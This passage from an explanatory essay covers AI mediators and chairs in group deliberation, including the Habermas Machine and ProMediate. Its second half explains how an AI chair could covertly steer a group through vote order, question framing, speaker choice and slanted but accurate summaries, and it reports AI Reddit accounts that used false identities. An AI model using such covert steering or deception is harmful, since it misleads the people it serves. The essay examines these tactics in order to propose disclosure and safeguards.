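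The voting rule, the Schulze method, compares the drafts in pairs. A draft that beats each of the others wins. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, the method disregards the narrowest of the three victories. Near-identical drafts don't split the vote, which matters because a language model often produces several versions of the same idea. Suppose a group of five has the following predicted rankings.

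| | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three members | A | B | C |
| Two members | B | C | A |

Draft A beats both B and C by three votes to two, so it wins, even though two of the five members like it least.

### What the Habermas Machine achieved

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues compared the system with human mediators by having one person in each of 75 groups write a rival statement. The other members preferred the AI's statement 56 per cent of the time. The human mediators were ordinary participants with some training and the promise of a bonus, so the result is weak evidence about professional mediators. The AI's statements were about a fifth longer, but they still received more endorsement after the researchers controlled for length. Outside raters found the AI's statements clearer, more informative and less likely to reflect the writer's own opinion, but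 not fairer as summaries or better at including the minority's view.

Groups also became less divided. The researchers measured agreement as the gap between the percentages of members on each side, so a group split three to two scores 20 points. The score rose by about eight points on average, and in one set of groups the proportion that were unanimous rose from 23 to 39 per cent. Groups whose members only read and rated each other's opinions didn't move closer together. However, groups seem to have converged similarly when they preferred the human mediator's statement, so the procedure may explain the convergence more than the AI does.

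Minorities made up 29 per cent of the members on average, and the first statements gave their opinions a weight of 29 per cent. After the round of criticism, that weight rose to 36 per cent. Members' own views still shifted towards the majority overall. In an online citizens' assembly of 200 people chosen to represent the British population, opinion moved in a consistent direction on five of nine questions, including prison numbers and asylum, but not on Brexit.

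### Objections to the Habermas Machine

Chooi and colleagues object that the voting rule can override a minority whenever a slight majority prefers something else. Minorities get extra weight only on average, which doesn't help a minority that loses badly in a particular group. They propose giving every minority a veto in proportion to its size. A fraction t of the members could block a draft if they all preferred more than a fraction 1 − t of the drafts to it. In the example above, the two dissenters are 40 per cent of the group, and both prefer two of the three drafts to A. Two-thirds is more than 60 per cent, so they can block A. All five members prefer B to C, which rules out C. That leaves B, which is everyone's first or second choice.

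Equal votes may also be unfair when the decision affects some members much more than others. Spang and Coeckelbergh raise this in *A fair Habermas Machine should account for unequal stakes*, a letter responding to the original paper. If Dev uses a wheelchair and the library has steps, counting his objection as one vote in four ignores how much more the decision affects him. But a system that gave extra weight to whoever claimed the highest stakes would reward exaggeration, so the group would have to decide which claims count.

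Palomo Hernández argues more broadly, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, that the system treats agreement as the necessary result of deliberation, whereas Habermas thought people should be open to agreement but might never reach it. Participants only write and rate statements in private, so they never have to defend a view to someone who rejects it. In the experiments, AI generated the questions and the designers removed those they thought might provoke offensive comments. Palomo Hernández accepts, however, that a group could use the system on its own questions. Volpe, in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, also questions the kind of agreement such a system produces.

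The 2026 follow-up by Tessler and colleagues answers part of this. A group statement can include the members' remaining disagreements, and it is meant as a proposal for further discussion, not a binding decision. They also suggest that people may be more honest in private because they needn't worry about what others will think, but accept that private mediation may do little to build trust between participants. That limitation matters more to a team that has to carry out its decision together than to a government that wants to know what compromise the public would accept.

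The follow-up also identifies weaknesses in the predictions. The second model may misjudge people who write in non-standard English, which would amount to miscounting their votes. Participants could also misstate their opinions to sway the result. Showing people their predicted rankings and letting them correct mistakes would help with the first problem but could make the second worse.

The original system doesn't check facts either, so if all the members are misinformed, the statement may be wrong. *Habermolt* (2026) reduces participants' work further by having AI representatives deliberate for them. That saves time, but it strengthens Palomo Hernández's objection, since people do even less of the arguing themselves.

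### Mediating a negotiation

In a negotiation, the parties want different things and may have good reasons not to agree. *ProMediate* (Liu, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested AI mediators on six cases from Harvard's negotiation training, such as a contract discussion between a drug company and a health insurer. Language models played the parties, each with its own ranking of the options. A generic mediator had simple instructions about when and how to step in. A "social" mediator first looked for misunderstandings, negative emotions, faulty reasoning and poor communication, then chose a strategy if the problem seemed urgent enough.

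Another language model scored how much each pair of parties agreed. Each figure in the table is the average rise in agreement, in percentage points, from the first ten turns to the last ten across 30 conversations.

| How the parties behaved | No mediator | Generic mediator | Social mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accommodating | 18.7 | 20.1 | 22.6 |
| Avoiding difficult topics | 17.5 | 14.3 | 13.3 |
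| No particular style | 11.4 | 10.9 | 11.4 |
| Competing | 6.8 | 7.0 | 10.7 |

The paper concludes that the social mediator helps most when the parties compete, and adds little or even disrupts agreement when they are inclined to compromise. The table only partly supports this. Compared with no mediator, the social one added just under four points with both accommodating and competing parties. The clear loss was with parties who avoided difficult topics, where agreement rose four points less than it did without a mediator.

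That loss may not be a failure, because a mediator that makes people discuss what they have been avoiding will reveal disagreement they may need to deal with before they sign anything. Liu and colleagues found no correlation between how skilful a remark seemed and whether agreement rose just after it. They suggest that competing parties sometimes reject good suggestions, and that good mediation can bring out conflict before resolving any. A mediator trained only to raise agreement could learn to leave the hardest topic until after the contract is signed.

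These results need testing on people, because simulated speakers tend to be unusually cooperative. Oh and colleagues add that the simulation gives the mediator a turn to speak, so it never has to find an opening. They also note that a negotiation has no objectively correct answer against which to judge the mediator's remarks.

### An even-handed machine or an accountable person

The case for an AI chair is that it has no friends in the room and no stake in the result. It can apply one rule to everybody and count turns exactly, while a human chair may not notice having called on the same person five times. Participants can also be allowed to inspect its rules. In the GUIDE study, the facilitator recorded which of its written rules it applied each time, so a member who felt ignored could check why.

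An AI chair with no stake in the discussion may still treat participants unequally. Some participants in the first GUIDE experiment complained that the facilitator followed up with only one or two of them. An AI can also favour someone because of how they write or what it associates with their job title, and as chair it can give that person extra speaking time. Applying the same rule to everyone can also be unfair, for instance when a two-minute limit includes someone who stammers.

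A human chair who knows the group can allow for this. The chair may know that Ben and Chloe quarrelled last week, or that Dev goes quiet when he disagrees. Participants in the first GUIDE experiment said the AI struggled to "read the room", and much of what a chair needs to know for that happened before the meeting started. A human chair also has to answer for a bad decision. If Ana is chairing and cuts Dev off, he can complain to her, and the team can ask someone else to chair next time. If an AI cuts him off, the fault may lie with the model, the company that sells it or the colleague who wrote its instructions. Tessler and colleagues leave open who should be responsible for training and running an AI mediator.

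The experiments don't settle whether a person or an AI is better at running an ordinary team's discussion. One compared the Habermas Machine with people who had only brief training as mediators, and in the city-choice experiment neither kind of facilitator changed the decision. Neither experiment compared an AI with someone who had chaired the same team for years. On present evidence, it makes sense for a person to chair and for the AI to keep time, count turns and draft summaries, which the chair can correct before the group relies on them. Tessler and colleagues likewise suggest that human facilitators could edit the Habermas Machine's drafts.

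The case for an AI chair is stronger when the group has no suitable person. Hundreds of small online discussions can't all have a trained moderator, and sometimes the only available chair is a party to the dispute. If Ana would normally chair but also wants the hotel, the group may be better off letting an AI assign speaking turns, provided Ana doesn't write its instructions.

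## Can an AI steer what a group discusses and decides without the group noticing?

Suppose Ana writes the instructions for the AI that chairs the meeting and tells it to put the hotel to the vote last. The AI never recommends the hotel, gives everyone equal time and counts the votes correctly. The hotel may still win only because it was put to the vote last.

### How the order of votes can decide the result

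Suppose Dev is away, and Ana, Ben and Chloe are choosing between a hotel (X), a library (Y) and a college (Z). They rank the venues as follows.

| | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | X | Y | Z |
| Ben | Y | Z | X |
| Chloe | Z | X | Y |

Ana and Chloe prefer X to Y, Ana and Ben prefer Y to Z, and Ben and Chloe prefer Z to X. Each venue beats one of the others by two votes to one and loses to the other by the same margin. This is a voting cycle, so the majority has no favourite. If the group compares two venues and then puts the winner against the third, the order of the votes determines the result.

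| First vote | Winner | Second vote | Final choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Y against Z | Y | Y against X | X |
| X against Z | Z | Z against Y | Y |
| X against Y | X | X against Z | Z |

The venue that enters last always wins, so Ana gets her hotel by leaving it until the end.

Ben could prevent this if he knew the others' rankings. He could vote for the college in the first round and get his second choice instead of his last. But if all three plan ahead like this, Ana can still get the hotel by leaving the library until the final round. Chloe then has to support the hotel in the first round, because the college would lose to the library, which she likes least.

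Cycles are uncommon in small groups. If every ranking is equally likely, three people choosing among three options produce a cycle in 12 of 216 cases, or about 6 per cent. In the other cases, one option beats both of the others and wins whatever the order of voting.

Whoever sets the agenda can also choose the question the group votes on. Suppose seven people are choosing a venue. Three like the hotel best, two prefer the library, then the hotel, and two prefer the college, then the hotel. The hotel would beat either rival five votes to two. But if the AI opens with "Do we want a hotel or a public building?" and people vote for the category that includes their favourite, the hotel loses four votes to three. The question sounds like a sensible way to begin, so nobody has much reason to suspect it.

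Plott and Levine (1978), in *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions*, describe using an agenda to influence a real group's decision. They belonged to a large flying club that would choose its fleet of aircraft by majority vote at a single meeting. A few hundred possible fleets remained, and members had strong, conflicting opinions. Plott and Levine had their own preferences and a chance to shape the agenda.

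Their theory covers votes between sets of options, like the question about public buildings. In it, each member follows one of several decision rules with a certain probability. For example, one person may vote for the set that contains their favourite, while another avoids the set that contains their least favourite. Plott and Levine then ran experiments and concluded that the club's decision "cannot be dismissed as accidental". They thought that controlling the agenda could by itself determine a decision in some circumstances, but didn't yet know how wide the range of such circumstances was.

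Groups may tolerate steering even when they can see it. In *Agenda Control and Reciprocity in Sequential Voting Decisions*, Fischbacher and Schudy had committees vote on a known series of proposals in a laboratory. Chairs who controlled the order of the proposals arranged it in their own favour. The other members punished them only weakly, because chairs returned favours more often than other members did.

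### How far agenda control can go

In 1976, the political scientist Richard McKelvey proved that a chair who controls the agenda can, in theory, use a series of majority votes to lead a group from any option to any other, including one that everybody likes less. The result applies to questions with at least two dimensions, such as cost and length, when every option would lose to some other option.

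For example, Ben lives 10 km east of Ana, and Chloe lives 5 km east and 9 km north of Ana. Each prefers the venue closer to home. The chair starts with a venue in the middle and proposes three replacements, one at a time.

| Venue (km from Ana's home) | Distance for Ana | For Ben | For Chloe | Who votes for the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 east, 3 north | 5.8 | 5.8 | 6.0 | Starting point |
| 0.3 east, 5.6 north | 5.6 | 11.2 | 5.8 | Ana and Chloe |
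| 0.3 east, 5.3 south | 5.3 | 11.1 | 15.1 | Ana and Ben |
| 19 east, 5 north | 19.6 | 10.3 | 14.6 | Ben and Chloe |

After three votes, each of which a majority won honestly, all three people have to travel further than they would have at the start.

The conditions are demanding, as Feld, Grofman and Miller (1989) explain in *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games*. The chair must know everyone's preferences and be able to add unlimited proposals. Members must not plan ahead, and must vote for whichever of the two venues they prefer, even if it is only 100 metres closer. The 1976 proof also assumed that preferences depend on distance, as on the map. McKelvey (1979) later extended the result to more general preferences in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*.

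Under British and American parliamentary procedure, a group normally votes on the existing arrangement last. That would stop the chair in this example, because all three people would vote to go back to the first venue. Feld and colleagues also showed that moving a group away from the centre of its members' preferences usually takes an impractical number of votes or wild swings between proposals, either of which the group would probably notice. An AI is therefore more likely to tip a decision between options that already have real support than to lead a group to one that nobody wants.

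An AI may meet one of McKelvey's conditions more easily than a human chair could. If it has read months of a team's messages, it may be able to predict quite well how each member will vote.

### Steering a conversation

Most teams decide by talking until one option seems to have won, rather than by holding a series of votes. An AI can influence that process in several ways.

An AI can open or close a topic. If Ana has just praised the hotel and the AI says "Shall we move on to lunch?", the discussion of the venue ends on her praise. Chloe can still object, but she has to pull the group back to a subject it has just left. The AI can also choose which venue to list first, and in a ten-minute meeting the group may spend six minutes on that one and hurry through the others.

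The AI also affects which arguments people hear when it chooses who speaks. Suppose Ben says the library is quiet, but Chloe once found it noisy. If the AI calls on Chloe next, the group hears about the noise. If it calls on Ana, who has never been there, the group may not. Each of these choices could have an innocent explanation. None requires the AI to say anything false or to talk much, so limiting its share of the conversation wouldn't prevent them.

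Summaries probably give an AI the most influence. Conversation analysts use the term "formulation" for a remark that restates what people have been saying, such as "So it's really about the money." In *Formulations as conversational objects*, Heritage and Watson (1979) studied how people do this during a conversation. *Conversation analysis and the study of social institutions* compares formulations in news and psychiatric interviews, and finds that television interviewers use them to clarify, transform or challenge what the interviewee has said. In a meeting, an AI's formulation can likewise change what the group thinks it has been discussing.

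Suppose the four colleagues make six points about the venue. Ana points out that the hotel costs £900, which is within their £1,000 budget, and that it has one room large enough for everyone. Ben replies that the library costs only £300, and that everyone will fit if the staff open the side room. Chloe says she found the library noisy. Dev says people can walk to the library from the station but would need a bus to the hotel. The AI could summarise this in either of these ways:

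- "The library costs £300 and the hotel £900. Everyone will fit in the library if the staff open the side room. People can walk there from the station."
- "The hotel costs £900, which is within the budget. It has one room large enough for everyone. Chloe found the library noisy."

Every sentence in both summaries is accurate, but the first makes the library look like the obvious choice and the second does the same for the hotel. If the AI asks "Is that right?", all four people can honestly say yes to either summary. Someone who checked each sentence against the transcript would find no errors, because the slant comes entirely from what the AI left out. Using the group's exact words wouldn't prevent this, since there are still 20 ways to choose three of the six points.

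### What studies of AI have found

*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which 1,506 people were asked to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some used a writing assistant that the researchers had set up to argue for one side. The assistant affected both the opinions in their posts, which 500 independent judges assessed, and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards. The experiment took place when GPT-3 was still a typical language model.

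In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat (2026) describes the experimental evidence for such shifts as still emerging, and uses 19 interviews and 1,291 writing sessions to examine how they happen. Reading the AI's suggestions and deciding whether to accept them replaced thinking up ideas. The writers didn't notice the AI's influence, and felt in full control because they could always edit the text.

Both studies concern individuals, but the effect could add up in a group whose members all use the same assistant. Suppose each of four people has a 50 per cent chance of naming cost as the main issue, and a slanted assistant raises this to 70 per cent. If their choices are otherwise independent, the chance that all four name cost rises from 6 to 24 per cent. When all four did, they would seem to have reached the same view separately.

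In the best-known case of hidden AI participants, University of Zurich researchers ran AI accounts in r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change it. According to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*, the accounts posted 1,783 comments over about four months. The researchers measured success by counting "deltas", which posters award to comments that have changed or seriously challenged their view.

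Live Science's *AI researchers ran a secret experiment on Reddit users* reports that a draft of the results suggested the AI comments were three to six times as persuasive as human ones. According to the researchers, users never raised concerns that an AI might have written the comments. But Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that some of the accounts used false identities, including a rape victim and a trauma counsellor. Part of the effect may therefore come from invented experience, which honest commenters couldn't match. Some users may also have suspected an AI without saying so.

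The researchers argued that the topic was important enough to justify breaking the forum's rules. The information scientist Casey Fiesler called the study "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen". Reddit banned the accounts and prepared legal demands, as 404 Media reported in *Reddit issuing formal legal demands against researchers who conducted secret AI experiment*.

The Zurich study measured whether individual Reddit posters changed their minds, and no group had to make a decision. Yan and colleagues, however, placed hidden AIs in groups of three and showed that they can change how a group's discussion goes. The Habermas Machine's revised statements gave minority opinions extra weight, so an AI's account of a group's opinion can differ from a headcount.

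None of these studies tested whether a slanted AI summary changes what a team decides. The flying-club and laboratory studies involved groups without an AI, and the writing studies involved an AI with one person at a time. It is reasonable to infer that an AI could steer a team this way, but the size of the effect is unknown.

### Where a hidden agenda comes from

An AI that keeps favouring the hotel may be following *an operator's instruction*. A company that runs a booking service could tell its AI to present partner hotels first. An employer could tell a meeting assistant to move on whenever staff bring up pay. The rules that rank an AI's sources of instructions may allow this, but the group can still be unaware of it. The instruction is written down, so someone can find it. Many instructions are harmless, such as one to keep meetings to half an hour, and an operator should have no trouble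 showing those to the group.

*Commercial interest* can also influence an AI without any written instruction. If a developer trains an AI partly on how often users make a purchase, the AI may learn to steer groups towards paid venues. Nobody would find this by reading the AI's instructions, but a tester could look for it with a version of the speaker-swap test that changes only which hotel pays the company a commission.

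One member's private request is a problem mainly because the others don't know about it. If Ana privately tells the AI to bring up the hotel whenever Ben mentions money, Ben will assume the AI is doing so without her prompting. The AI can raise the hotel for Ana if it tells everyone that a member asked it to. It should refuse to steer the discussion for her in secret, even if she is in charge of the budget, because her right to make a decision doesn't give her the right to mislead her colleagues about how the discussion works.

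Finally, the bias may be unintended. A model might list hotels first because they come first in its training text about business events. Asking the developer wouldn't help, since the developer doesn't know either.

An unintended bias shows up only over many meetings. Suppose an AI lists three venues, one of them a hotel, at each of 90 meetings. If the order is random, the hotel should come first about 30 times, and rarely more than 40. If it comes first 60 times, the order is biased towards it. The people in any one meeting can't tell, because a random order would also put the hotel first a third of the time.

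### Disclosure and the EU AI Act

A group can't guard against an AI it doesn't know about, and European law now requires disclosure. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required providers to design AI systems so that people who interact with them directly know they are dealing with an AI. The EU's AI Office and national authorities began enforcing the Act that day, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). A company that breaks the transparency rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower if the company is small or medium-sized.

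The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) say that the provider has to ensure that each new person learns about the AI by their first interaction with it, so telling only the person who started the meeting isn't enough. A notice buried in the terms of use doesn't count, and neither does a vague label such as "assistant". An AI agent should also disclose whom it acts for, so if Ana's personal agent joins the chat to argue for the hotel, the others should learn that it is hers.

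Some AI participants fall outside this duty. Providers don't have to announce an AI when its nature is obvious, and one of the Commission's examples is an internal assistant for trained staff who know they are using AI. The duty also doesn't cover tools that only transcribe or systems that researchers develop and use solely for science, though research ethics and data protection law still apply to those research systems. Because the duty concerns people who interact directly with the AI, it is less clear whether it applies to someone who only listens while the AI talks to others.

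Article 50 also requires providers to put machine-readable marks on text, images, audio and video that their systems generate, with exceptions such as standard editing. Systems on the market before 2 August had until 2 December 2026 to comply, so this duty now applies to them too. Readers can use a mark to tell that an AI wrote a summary, but not to find out what the AI omitted.

The Act also bans particularly harmful systems that manipulate people, but that ban may well not cover a slightly slanted list of venues. Article 50 does not require an AI to show a group its instructions or explain why it raised one topic before another.

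Groups therefore have reason to ask for more than the law requires. A useful notice would describe the AI's job, who wrote its instructions, who can change them, and whether anyone earns money from its suggestions. The AI could put this in two or three sentences and link to the full instructions. Even a complete notice has limits. Bhat's writers knew they were using an AI and still missed its influence, and the instructions won't reveal a bias that the model picked up in training.

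### Approval, shuffling and open logs

Asking members to approve a summary catches mistakes better than omissions. People who see the AI's version first may react to what is there, as Bhat's writers did. The AI could instead ask each person to write down their most important point before it shows the summary, then include all of those points. In the venue example, Chloe would write "noise" and Dev would write "walking distance", so neither slanted summary would pass. This takes a minute or two, which is worthwhile before a decision but excessive after every topic.

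*Shuffling the options* helps when position gives one of them an advantage. In a text chat, the AI can show each member the list in a different order. In a spoken meeting, everyone hears the same order, so shuffling only randomizes which option gets the advantage. Shuffling also doesn't help an option that the AI left off the list or described in a single dull line. Members should be able to add options before the discussion starts.

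In formal votes, shuffling would only pick a winner at random from the cycle between X, Y and Z. It is better for everyone to rank all three venues at once. The AI can then report that each venue loses to another, and the group can decide how to break the tie, perhaps by choosing the cheapest. If the group compares options in pairs, it should finish by comparing the winner with the option it started from. This would have brought the three colleagues on the map back to their first venue.

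*Logs open to all members* let people check how the AI reached a summary or an agenda. A useful log would contain the AI's instructions and any changes to them, the options it considered but didn't mention, and any member's request to influence the discussion. It would show Ben that Ana had asked for the hotel to come last. Few people will read the log after an ordinary meeting, but someone who suspects a pattern can compare the logs from 90 meetings.

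Open logs can conflict with privacy. For example, Chloe's colleagues shouldn't be able to read about her hospital appointment in the log. The log can leave out personal facts and still include requests to promote an option or avoid a topic, as long as members know this before they write to the AI privately. The company that runs the AI usually also controls the log, so it could leave out its own instructions. A group deciding something important, such as which supplier to pay, should have someone outside that company check the records, or have a member write the agenda and the final summary.
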